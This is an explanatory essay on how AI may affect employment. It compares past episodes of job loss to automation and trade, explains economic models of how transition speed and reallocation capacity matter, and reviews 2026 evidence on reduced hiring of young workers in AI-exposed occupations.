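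"Answering the Call of Automation" traced about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Because most women changed their names when they married, it used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them. It compared each operator with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not switched to dial. After ten years, operators whose exchange had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Older women were especially likely to have left the workforce. The average effect is smaller than one might expect, because many young women of the time would have stopped working anyway.

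A government report from 1933 followed 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had found work elsewhere, in jobs such as shop assistant, clerk and waitress. Many of them had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women in cities that had kept their operators. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and some became waitresses, at lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages had dropped to make room for them, although wage data for the period are limited.

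At the same time, offices across the country were hiring women in large numbers, and white-collar jobs rose from about 20 percent of women's non-farm employment in 1900 to nearly 50 percent in 1950. The comparison between cities removes this trend from the estimates, but the trend still gave the young women other jobs to take. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the job losses tended to outweigh the new work where demand was weaker, in manufacturing towns and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

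### American farm workers

The movement of workers out of farming was the largest out of any occupation in American history, and it did the least visible damage for its size. The US Department of Agriculture's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (2005) gives farming's share of employment as 41 percent in 1900, 21.5 percent in 1930, 16 percent in 1945 and 4 percent in 1970. The farm population fell from about 30 million in 1940 to under 10 million in 1970. Tractors replaced horses and the people who drove and fed them, and mechanical harvesters took over cotton picking in about twenty years after the Second World War.

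Most of those who left farming moved to towns and cities and took jobs in factories, construction and services. In a talk summarised in Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, the economist Erik Hurst says displaced farmers could move into manufacturing because the skills gap was small and factories were growing at the time. In many cases, factory jobs drew workers away before machines replaced them. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev's *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986) attributes most of the decline in hand picking to rising wages elsewhere, which drew pickers away and made machines worth buying. In the early 1930s, when cities had few jobs, the farm population grew. Weak farm incomes may have helped cause the Depression.

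Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022) found in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* that new generations entering the labour market accounted for nearly half of the fall in farm employment around the world in the 20th century. Farmers' children went into other work, and their parents farmed until they retired.

This route was gentler than the weavers', but it did not work for everyone. In 1967 a presidential commission counted 14 million poor people in rural America and called its report *The People Left Behind*. Sharecroppers in the South, many of them Black, had little schooling, no land and few savings when they lost their livelihoods. Mechanisation, segregation and farm policy all contributed to their poverty, and it is hard to separate their effects.

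### The China shock

China's exports to the United States grew very fast after the early 1990s, and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Trade displaced these workers rather than machines, but for a furniture worker in North Carolina, losing a job to a factory in Guangdong was little different from losing it to a robot. The shock was fast and hit particular towns, which makes its effects easier to trace.

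In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries competed with Chinese goods to those whose industries didn't. To separate the rise in imports caused by China's growth from any rise caused by American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries. They estimated that Chinese competition caused about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, counting suppliers and local businesses.

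*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that the growth in import competition from China had levelled off around 2010, but that the affected places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Economists had expected people to change industries or move away, but jobs in other sectors had made up for only about 14 percent of the loss in manufacturing employment, and few people had left apart from immigrants and adults under 40.

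*Places versus People* (2025), their more recent paper with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, follows individual workers through tax and employment records. By 2019 the affected places had more than regained the number of jobs they had lost, but few former factory workers moved into the new ones. These were in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and often paid low wages. They went mostly to people who had been too young to work when the shock hit, to immigrants, and to women and college graduates.

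The total national loss is less certain than the local damage. Comparisons between places, including the telephone study, can show that one place did worse than another, but they can't capture gains that reached all of them, such as cheaper goods. *US Exports and Employment* (Feenstra, Ma and Xu, 2019) found that jobs from growing American exports largely offset the losses to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. If so, the country lost few jobs overall, though the export jobs were often in other places and went to other people.

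### What losing a job costs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) provides the standard measure of harm to individuals. It uses Pennsylvania's administrative records to compare the earnings of workers who left an employer during a mass layoff in the early 1980s, after at least six years there, with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. The gap opened before the layoff, as hours and pay shrank at the failing firms, and then widened abruptly. Six years after the layoff, the displaced workers still earned about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs.

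Age and sex made little difference to the loss. Even workers who found a new job at a similar firm earned much less than before, so changing industries cannot fully explain the loss. Part of it probably came from losing the benefit of knowledge and seniority that only their old employer paid for. Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job, since its steel industry was collapsing during a recession. But the sample left out people who had stopped earning altogether, which makes the average loss look smaller.

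Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) shows that losing a job costs more when unemployment is high. Men who lost a steady job in a mass layoff missed out on the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the following decades if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

The children of displaced workers can lose as well. Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens (2008) found in Canadian tax records that sons whose fathers had lost jobs when a firm closed earned about 9 percent less as adults than the sons of similar men who had not. In the telephone case, "the next generation" that did well was young people in the same town, and the operators' own children might have done worse.

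### Where the cases agree and disagree

Total employment recovered in every case except possibly hand spinning, mostly because younger people went into different work rather than because displaced workers found equally good jobs. Older workers stayed on at lower pay, took worse jobs or stopped working. Statistics on total employment don't show whether a recovery happened this way or because everyone displaced found a new job.

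Recovery took much longer in some cases than in others. In cities that automated their telephone exchanges, young women's employment held steady from the first census after the switch. Towns that competed with Chinese imports took more than ten years to regain the jobs they had lost, and their employment rates still lagged in 2019. Many English parishes still had too little work for women sixty years after the first spinning machines.

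Harm also did not grow with the number of people affected. Farming shed far more workers than the telephone exchanges or the furniture factories, yet the people who left it generally fared better than the weavers did. The farm workers and the young women in cities that automated their telephone exchanges both had another sector within reach that was already hiring people like them. Such work came a generation late for the weavers, and rural spinners found hardly any. Differences in the laws and relief available to these workers also account for some of the contrast.

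Which past case most closely matches AI depends on whether such a sector exists. Either way, a 50-year-old bookkeeper whose firm automates the accounts will probably fare as older telephone operators did. The prospects of a 20-year-old who had planned to become a bookkeeper are much harder to predict from this history, because they depend on what other employers want by then.

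## Does a faster transition do more harm than a slow one?

Britain's handloom weavers probably fared worse than telephone operators, even though power looms took about forty years to replace the weavers and a telephone exchange switched to dial in a few minutes. Allen's figures for 1820–45 give power looms an adoption speed κ of about 0.2, slightly slower than the 0.25 for generative AI among US workers. Historical evidence can't establish whether the weavers would have suffered even more if looms had spread in ten years, but economists can study the effect of speed in a model by changing it and holding everything else fixed.

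### A queue for other work

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, built a model of this kind. It starts from a fixed share of tasks that machines will eventually take over, written ı̄, with one worker per task. Firms automate these tasks along the logistic curve. If a is the part of ı̄ that they have automated so far, the inflow of newly displaced workers, as a share of all workers per year, is

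inflow = ı̄κa(1 − a)

The product a(1 − a) is largest at the halfway point, where it equals 1/4, so the peak inflow is ı̄κ/4. Doubling κ doubles the peak inflow, but the total number of displaced workers is ı̄ at any speed.

Displaced workers join a pool, U, of people who are retraining and looking for other work. They find it at the rate ρ, the economy's reallocation capacity, or give up and leave the labour force for good at the rate μ:

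dU/dt = ı̄κa(1 − a) − (ρ + μ)U

Suppose that ı̄ is 20 percent and ρ is 0.5 a year, so that finding other work takes two years on average, and that nobody gives up (μ = 0). Unemployment from this source grows only while the inflow exceeds the outflow, ρU. Since the inflow never exceeds ı̄κ/4, this unemployment cannot exceed ı̄κ/(4ρ). The table compares a κ of 0.15, the speed at which US factories adopted electric drive, with 0.6, the top of Levy Yeyati's range for AI.

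| | κ = 0.15 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% of the automation | 29 | 7 |
| Peak inflow, share of workers per year | 0.75% | 3% |
| Upper limit on unemployment from this source | 1.5% | 6% |
| Actual peak, from solving the equation | about 1.5% | about 5% |
| Total time unemployed, years per worker in the economy | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the fast case, the peak stays below the limit because the inflow is at its highest only briefly. All these figures exclude ordinary unemployment.

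The limit depends on the ratio of κ to ρ, so halving ρ raises it as much as doubling κ. If ρ were 0.125, meaning displaced workers took eight years on average to find other work, even the slow transition would have a limit of 6 percent. The handloom weavers were in roughly this position, because the machine that replaced them spread slowly but there were hardly any other jobs nearby. Levy Yeyati therefore treats reallocation capacity and speed as complements. A country that gets better at moving people into new work can automate faster without doing more harm, and he prefers building that capacity to relying only on rules that slow adoption.

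### The same unemployment in fewer years

The last row of the table shows that total unemployment is the same at any speed. Twenty percent of workers lose their jobs and spend an average of two years unemployed, which comes to 0.4 years per worker across the whole workforce. A faster transition concentrates this unemployment in fewer years, so it does more harm only if a year of unemployment is worse when many other people are unemployed too.

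Davis and von Wachter's evidence from mass layoffs suggests that a faster transition does more harm per job lost, since men who lost jobs when unemployment was above 8 percent lost twice as much in earnings as those who lost them when it was below 6. With ordinary unemployment of 4 percent, the slow transition in the table would raise the total to about 5.5 percent and the fast one to about 9, so the larger loss would apply only in the fast one. This may overstate the harm of a fast transition, because most employers cut back at once in a recession but need not do so while a productive technology spreads.

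Levy Yeyati relies on a different mechanism, permanent exit from the labour force. In his model, the exit rate μ rises when many workers are newly displaced relative to the number finding work. It also rises when wages fall in the occupations that machines can't do, because lower wages make retraining less worthwhile. If μ were constant, the same fraction of displaced workers, μ/(ρ + μ), would give up however fast the transition was.

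His main simulation sets ı̄ at 35 percent and ρ at 0.2. About 7 percent of the working-age population eventually leaves the labour force for good in the slow transition (κ = 0.15), compared with about 15 percent in the fast one (κ = 1). Wages in the remaining occupations fall further at first in the fast transition, but after about 33 years they are higher than in the slow one because fewer people are left to compete for the work. They end at 85 percent of their original level, compared with 80 percent in the slow transition, so comparing final wages alone would make the fast transition look better.

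### What the model takes for granted

Part of the result comes from how Levy Yeyati sets up the problem. The amount of automation is fixed, so faster adoption brings the gains forward without making them larger. Their total value is therefore capped, while the costs of speed keep growing. These assumptions almost guarantee an ideal speed below the maximum. If faster adoption also led to more inventions, or to a cure arriving ten years earlier, the ideal speed would be higher.

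The model also leaves out the wage gains that workers in the remaining occupations would get from a richer economy. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this exaggerates both how many people give up and the case for intervention. His baseline doesn't include new kinds of work either, and fewer people leave for good in an extension that adds them.

His estimate that firms adopt AI too fast is weaker than the general argument. He calculates an ideal κ of 0.36 and compares it with a market speed of 0.90, which he calls illustrative. But his range for AI, based on adoption surveys, is 0.3 to 0.6, which includes the ideal. He also sets the cost of a year of permanent exit at five times that of a year of unemployment. According to his list of calibration targets, he chose the cost of exit to match the gap between market speed and ideal speed. This is circular, because the model is supposed to estimate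 that gap.

Total labour income over the transition is higher with fast adoption until about year 76, and after that the difference is only 0.7 percent. In this simulation, the case against fast adoption therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight one gives to the extra 8 percent of people who never work again. Giving them a lot of weight seems right, but that is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the simulation.

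The model also represents crowding oddly, and the intuition behind it is probably sounder than the formula. Levy Yeyati measures crowding as the ratio of new arrivals to the number of people finding work, ρU. But ρU grows in proportion to the pool of people waiting, so the ratio is highest at the very beginning, when hardly anyone is waiting, and that is when workers in the model give up fastest. A training system with a fixed number of places would get more crowded as the pool grew. A faster transition would then do harm even if nobody became discouraged, because people would wait longer.

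Levy Yeyati's historical example gives his argument little support. After Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line at Highland Park in 1913–14, output per worker tripled within eighteen months and annual staff turnover reached 370 percent. Levy Yeyati treats this as evidence that the labour market could not keep up. But turnover that high mostly means people were quitting, and Ford responded by more than doubling their pay. Workers who quit so readily presumably had other jobs to go to, so this looks more like an economy with a high ρ.

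*Too fast to adjust* (2026), a later paper on AI and limited adjustment capacity, estimates how large the gains must be to justify a faster transition. In its simulations, the faster transition breaks even in welfare if full adoption would raise labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent, and in market output if the further gain is 12 percent. Georgieva's forecast that AI could make the world economy about 5 percent larger within a decade would fall short of both. The comparison is loose, since her figure covers every country and only the first ten years, but it suggests that whether a faster transition does more harm depends on how large AI's eventual gains are. The paper also cites Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, who show that automation can be too fast if displaced workers move slowly into other jobs and can't borrow to support themselves in the meantime.

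### Firms that need time to grow

A fast transition can also do harm because firms' sales take time to grow. A company that starts using AI may immediately need fewer hours of work per unit, but it needs time to find customers for more units. Esposito and Zhang simulate this delay in a model where AI computing becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a new product takes 25 percent less of the founder's effort. Existing products take about three and a half years to grow halfway to their new, larger scale. They then vary how long the efficiency gain takes to arrive.

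| Time over which the gain arrives | Largest fall in hours of paid work | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | 3 |
| 2 years | 1.1% | 4 |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 6 |
| 7 years | 0.2% | 7 |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 7 |

Employment falls about twenty times as far at its worst point if the gain arrives suddenly as it does if the same gain is spread over seven years. If existing firms could expand immediately, even the sudden gain would cut hours by less than 0.1 percent, so the damage comes from a mismatch between how fast the gain arrives and how fast firms can expand. A mismatch in speed also causes the damage in Levy Yeyati's model. Spreading the gain over just two years removes three-quarters of the fall, which is encouraging because slowing a technology by two years is much easier to imagine than slowing it by twenty.

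These figures probably understate the harm to people. The model has a single household that owns all the firms and shares all the income, and wages adjust until everyone works as much as they want to. Real wages initially fall by 9 percent in the sudden case, but the model leaves out unemployment, retraining and workers who never find another job. Zhang works for the AI company micro1, and Esposito divides his time between micro1 and Northeastern University. Their emphasis on the jobs AI may create suits the company's interests, though they are open about where their evidence is weak.

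Esposito and Zhang compare the simulation with US payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026. Since late 2022, industries whose workers are more exposed to language models had lost more jobs at existing workplaces. The difference was 1.1 percent of their 2019 employment, with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance. They conclude that a sudden gain of the size they simulate has not happened, but that the data fit a gain spread over seven years as well as they fit no effect at all.

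Esposito and Zhang's evidence from the computer era concerns the order of job losses and gains. Between 1978 and 1998, employment at firms that had existed before 1978 fell by 5.7 million, while firms founded in 1978 or later added 43.1 million jobs and came to account for 42 percent of payroll employment. Each year's new firms together still had about 80 percent of their initial jobs after five years. Old firms close and new ones open in any twenty-year period, and they grant that these totals alone do not identify an effect of technology.

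Their comparison of 84 industries, ranked by how closely the jobs in them matched the automation patents of the 1980s, is more informative. By 1982, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than another had lost additional jobs at its older firms equal to about 5 percent of its 1978 employment (standard error 1.8). Extra job gains at its newer firms had offset less than a fifth of this loss. By 1998, the extra loss at older firms was 9.4 percent and the extra gain at newer firms was 5.9 percent, with standard errors of 6.6 and 7.2, so the later gains could be zero. The early losses are fairly well established, but they may partly reflect the 1982 recession.

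If losses do come first, speed matters because AI can shorten the time existing firms take to shed work, but it isn't clear that AI can shorten the time new firms take to find customers nearly as much.

### Why older workers moved in 1910 but not in 1990

Both models take as given the speed at which workers or firms adjust. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) argue that this speed depends on the technology. They call a transition "fast" when workers move quickly into the growing occupations. This is closer to a high ρ than to a high κ, and it is good for workers, so their findings don't contradict Levy Yeyati's warning about speed.

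US census data on men aged 16 to 64 show how employment and wages changed during two technological transitions. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists, toolmakers and similar workers. Employment in these manufacturing occupations grew quickly relative to others between 1900 and 1920. After 1980, information technology raised demand for workers such as scientists, instructors and managers. In the occupations that used it most, relative wages jumped in the 1980s, but relative employment grew only after 2000. Slow adoption by firms can't easily explain this delay, since wages would then have risen slowly too, so employers evidently wanted these workers well before they could get them.

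The two periods also differ in who moved into the growing occupations. In the forty years after 1900, men over 30 moved almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 percent larger. After 1980, the response of younger men was 124 percent larger and older men hardly moved, so the growth came almost entirely from new generations.

Adão and his colleagues attribute much of the difference to skill specificity, which means how far the skills in the growing occupations differ from those in the rest of the economy. They describe each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, as shares that add up to one. The distance between occupations o and p is then

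D = Σ x(o) ln[x(o)/x(p)]

where x is the share of each type of task, and the sum runs over the three types. Two occupations with the same mix have a distance of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmhand's work is 50 percent manual, 30 percent routine and 20 percent cognitive. A machinist with a mix of 40, 40 and 20 is at a distance of only 0.03 from the farmhand. A software engineer with a mix of 10, 20 and 70 is at a distance of 0.63.

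The occupations that gained most from information technology had a greater average distance from all other occupations than the rest did. There was no such relationship for manufacturing in 1900. Among occupations that benefited from information technology, the more distant ones grew less and saw larger wage increases, as one would expect if outsiders found them hard to enter.

The measure is crude because it uses only three types of task, which don't distinguish a nurse from a lawyer very well. Its data on the content of jobs come from the late twentieth century, so the researchers had to assume that occupations ranked in much the same way in 1900. They also acknowledge they haven't shown that skill specificity explains the whole difference between the two periods. But the contrast between older and younger workers is large. The obvious alternative explanation, that moving was generally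 easier in 1900, is unconvincing because a move into manufacturing then often meant leaving the countryside for a city, with little insurance against failure.

They estimate that people already working when information technology arrived could expect to see only about half of the eventual adjustment in their lifetimes. The welfare loss from slow adjustment is about a third smaller in a version of their model where workers respond strongly to wages in other occupations. The same training programmes would have moved far more people in 1910 than in 1990, so ρ in Levy Yeyati's model depends on more than training programmes and labour laws.

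### How far AI will ask people to move

In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), the same three economists say the adjustment to AI could be quick or slow. Language models may be fairly easy to use with the skills people already have, which would make the adjustment quick. More advanced applications may require highly specific skills, and the transition would then depend on young people entering the workforce, as it did with computers.

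Even if AI is very easy to use, the transition could still have high skill specificity. A bookkeeper may learn to use a chatbot in an afternoon, but if the chatbot does the bookkeeping, the difficulty of the transition depends on how much the skills needed in growing occupations differ from the bookkeeper's own. Another office job would require similar skills, but AI may soon be able to do that job too. Nursing or electrical work would require very different skills, which a 50-year-old is unlikely to learn.

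Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026) adds older and younger workers to his model. The older workers complete retraining less often and give up more readily, so an ageing workforce does worse in a fast transition even if its training system is as good as before.

Relying on young workers to make the transition has another difficulty this time. New generations could move into the occupations that grew with computers because employers were eager to hire them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026) puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. These young people may be going into other occupations, which is how adjustment through new generations should work. But if firms stop hiring beginners in general, a slow transition that depends on each new generation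 would stall too.

### Could a sudden shock get more help?

Some people argue that a faster transition would do less harm because governments would be forced to respond. They argue that if AI displaces a few thousand workers at a time over twenty years, each group's losses will look like a local problem or a personal failure, and politicians will do little beyond recommending retraining. If ten million office workers lose their jobs in one year, no government could ignore them, because the losses would obviously not be the workers' fault and the victims would include educated people who vote and know how to press their case. The usual example is the pandemic of 2020, when the US government began sending cheques to most households within weeks of the first lockdowns. Towns that lost their factories to Chinese competition declined over a decade without comparable help.

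The argument is consistent with Levy Yeyati's model. Suppose a fast transition, with a κ of 0.6, prompts the government to double ρ from 0.5 to 1, while a slow one, with a κ of 0.15, leaves ρ at 0.5. The upper limit on unemployment is higher in the fast transition, at 3 percent rather than 1.5. But the fast transition does less harm as measured by total time unemployed, which is 0.2 years per worker, compared with 0.4 in the slow one.

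The calculation assumes that ρ is higher from the start, but a fast transition leaves little time to raise it. The inflow of displaced workers rises from half its peak to its peak in about three years with a κ of 0.6, and in about twelve with a κ of 0.15. If a government waits for clear evidence, passes a law and then sets up training, the training would probably come too late for the worst of the fast transition. Levy Yeyati likewise argues that institutions do much more good if they exist before the peak.

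The pandemic is also a poor guide to what the response would achieve. Cheques replaced lost income, but most people went back to work because restaurants, shops and offices reopened. Workers displaced by AI would need different jobs, and money alone wouldn't get them those jobs. It would still support them while they searched, and it would ease the borrowing problem that Beraja and Zorzi describe.

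Political attention can also lead to repression, as it did at Peterloo in 1819, when troops charged a crowd of protesters. Modern democracies are much more likely to respond with financial aid than with force. But a large and sudden loss of jobs would also create a fight over who should pay for that aid, and the firms that had gained from AI would have a strong interest in the outcome.

Governments could also respond to a slow transition. If a government doubled ρ during the slow transition, the upper limit on unemployment would be 0.75 percent and total time unemployed would be 0.2 years per worker. Both figures are at least as good as those for the fast transition with the same response. The case for a sudden shock therefore depends on the prediction that governments won't act without one.

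## Will new work appear, as it did before?

Total employment has grown over the past two centuries, even where displaced workers did badly. Machines made goods cheaper, so people bought more of them, and new kinds of work appeared.

How much a lower price helps employment in an industry depends on how much more people buy. Suppose a machine raises output per worker, A, and the price falls in the same proportion. If sales rise by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in the price, employment in the industry is proportional to A^(ε − 1). When output per worker doubles, employment doubles if ε is 2 and falls by 29 percent if ε is 0.5. Cheap machine-spun yarn increased demand for cotton cloth so much that some 200,000 more people had taken up handloom weaving by 1820. By contrast, people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper, so farms shed most of their workers, and customers spent the money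 they saved on things that other people made. Computer programming may be starting to resemble farming. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that programming employment has fallen over the past two years in France and the United States while the industry's value added has been rising.

David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that had appeared only after 1940. The Census Bureau matches the jobs people report to an index of tens of thousands of titles, which it revises from time to time. The four economists compared successive editions of the index to identify new titles, such as airplane designer and wind turbine technician. They then based their estimate on the mix of old and new titles within each occupation.

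Some of these titles, such as sommelier, are only new names for existing occupations. But the researchers also compared the titles with the text of patents. They found that new titles appeared mainly in occupations where inventions extended what workers could produce, and much less where inventions took over their tasks. This pattern is consistent with most of the new work being real. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factory and office jobs with middling pay, and after 1980 it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

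If 60 percent of jobs moved into new titles over 78 years at a steady rate, about 1.2 percent of all jobs did so each year. A fast AI transition, with an adoption speed κ of 0.6 and a fifth of all tasks to automate, would displace up to 3 percent of workers a year at its peak. New work at its historical pace could not absorb that many workers, although some could take jobs with old titles.

### If machines can learn the new work too

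An automatic telephone exchange could connect calls but couldn't type letters, so young women who might have been operators became typists. Earlier machines were all this narrow, and none could do a new task when it first appeared. An AI system that has learned bookkeeping may also be able to learn whatever job appears next. If so, new tasks would still appear, but firms would give many of them to machines from the start.

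The amount of new work people have at any time is roughly the rate at which it appears multiplied by how long it takes before machines can do it. If new work appears at 1.2 percent of jobs a year and machines can't do it for 40 years, it adds up to nearly half of all jobs. If machines can do it after only five years, it adds up to 6 percent. New work would then have to appear eight times as fast to make up the difference, and a worker who retrained for it might have to retrain again before recovering the cost of the first course.

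The economist Wassily Leontief made a bleaker version of this argument in the early 1980s. He thought human labour might lose its role in production, as horses had when tractors arrived. According to a 2015 essay by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, "Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?", the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread. By 1960 only 3 million were left. An observer in 1900 could have cited sixty years in which work for horses grew alongside new technology, much as people now cite two centuries of growing employment.

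A farmer kept a working horse as long as its work was worth more than its feed and stabling. The tractor pushed the value of that work below the cost of the feed. Machines can limit wages in a similar way. Suppose a person can check ten invoices an hour and a machine can check them for $2 each. No employer would then pay the person more than $20 an hour to check invoices, and if the machine's price drops to 20 cents, the limit drops to $2. The person can move to a task where machines are still expensive, but horses had few other uses because they were valued almost entirely for their muscle.

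The comparison fails in other ways. Horses owned nothing, so all the gains from tractors went to others. People own the machines, although workers without savings own almost no share of AI companies. Horses also bought nothing, whereas human customers may still want a human nurse or singer even if a machine is cheaper. And people can vote, so those who lose their wages can still demand a share of what machines produce, and governments can tax the owners to provide it. The horse comparison is therefore a reasonable warning about wages but a poor forecast of people's total income.

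### Tasks that hold up all the others

A very different argument holds that human work could become more valuable as machines improve, even if no new tasks appear. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which output requires many tasks and a firm can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. If Yᵢ is the amount done of task i, total output is

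Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output can't exceed the amount done of the scarcest task.

With two tasks and a σ of 1/2, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Suppose a machine drafts reports and people check them. With 2 units of drafting and 2 of checking, output is 1, and the machine's owner and the checkers split the income equally. If the machine gets nine times better, drafting rises to 18 units but output rises only to 1.8, and it could never exceed 2 however good the machine became. The checkers now receive 90 percent of the income, and their pay has more than tripled. They are no better at their job than before, but checking has become scarce relative to drafting.

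Jones and Tonetti work out how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain in GDP from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
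|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

With their preferred σ of 0.3, even infinite productivity in all cognitive work raises GDP by just under a fifth. This is probably too low, because the calculation leaves out what former office workers could add to the output of the remaining tasks. The result also depends heavily on σ, as the table shows, and a value estimated from past production may not hold for AI. Firms can sometimes redesign a process so that it no longer needs the scarce step, as factories did when they got rid of their shafts.

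Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* offers some everyday support for weak links. Each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

Workers' long-run share of income depends on whether every task can be automated. In one simulation, Jones and Tonetti assume that 3 percent of tasks always need people, perhaps rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia. Capital's share of income then eventually falls to zero, and nearly all income goes to labour. In another, all tasks are automated within a finite time, and capital's share rises to 100 percent. Yet if machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business since 1950, growth in the two simulations is indistinguishable for about 75 years. If all machines improve as fast as those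 in the computer industry have, growth explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much work machines took over in each decade. To produce it, the two economists asked an OpenAI research tool to list tasks and the dates they were automated, a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half of what the tool reported, their estimate of the minimum rate at which machines have improved relative to workers drops from 3.6 percent a year to 0.1 percent. Others think the model is too cautious. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because its author expects automation to come much earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists and AI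 researchers to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

The model also has a single wage, and workers move freely to whichever tasks still require human labour. In practice, a bookkeeper can't rewire a building, and if a million displaced office workers did learn to, electricians' pay would fall. So weak links could keep human labour valuable overall while leaving many of today's workers with little to offer.

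### What each side has to assume

Anyone who expects AI to repeat the past must assume that new tasks will keep arriving and that people will remain cheaper than machines at them for long enough to build a career. The weak-links argument doesn't require new tasks. In that argument, a satellite-guided tractor is just a new way to do the old task of tilling soil. The argument does depend on there being tasks that firms can't do without and that machines can't do at a competitive price. People who take the horse comparison literally must assume that machines will learn practically all of these tasks, including physical ones, and that there will be enough chips and robots to do them everywhere.

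The weak-links argument seems convincing for the near future, since plenty of work still has to be done by hand or needs someone who can be held responsible. It is less convincing as a forecast for fifty years ahead, because it explains why any remaining human tasks would be valuable but doesn't show that any will remain.

### Employment data in 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers'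 employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed group and 6 percent overall.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs fell too, and base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. The researchers also used data on whether people hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude or get its help with them. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation, but didn't fall where they mostly get help. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

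Other findings in the same paper weaken the case against AI. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or the cause may still be AI, which is good at what people learn in college. Exposed occupations had also boomed in the pandemic. Of the 30 points they have lost since mid-2020, about 13 reversed that boom, and the other 17 took them below their level before the boom.

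The result may not hold for the whole country either. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large national survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation flawed when the reported decline was 16 percent. Interest rates are one rival explanation, since they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, though their measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

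France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. Contract terminations have also fallen, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

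MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada came to a different conclusion in November 2026. This finding doesn't directly contradict the French and American results, because several things can reduce youth hiring at once, and how much each one matters can differ between countries. But it is a reason not to blame AI for every graduate who can't find work.

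### A slow start or a small effect?

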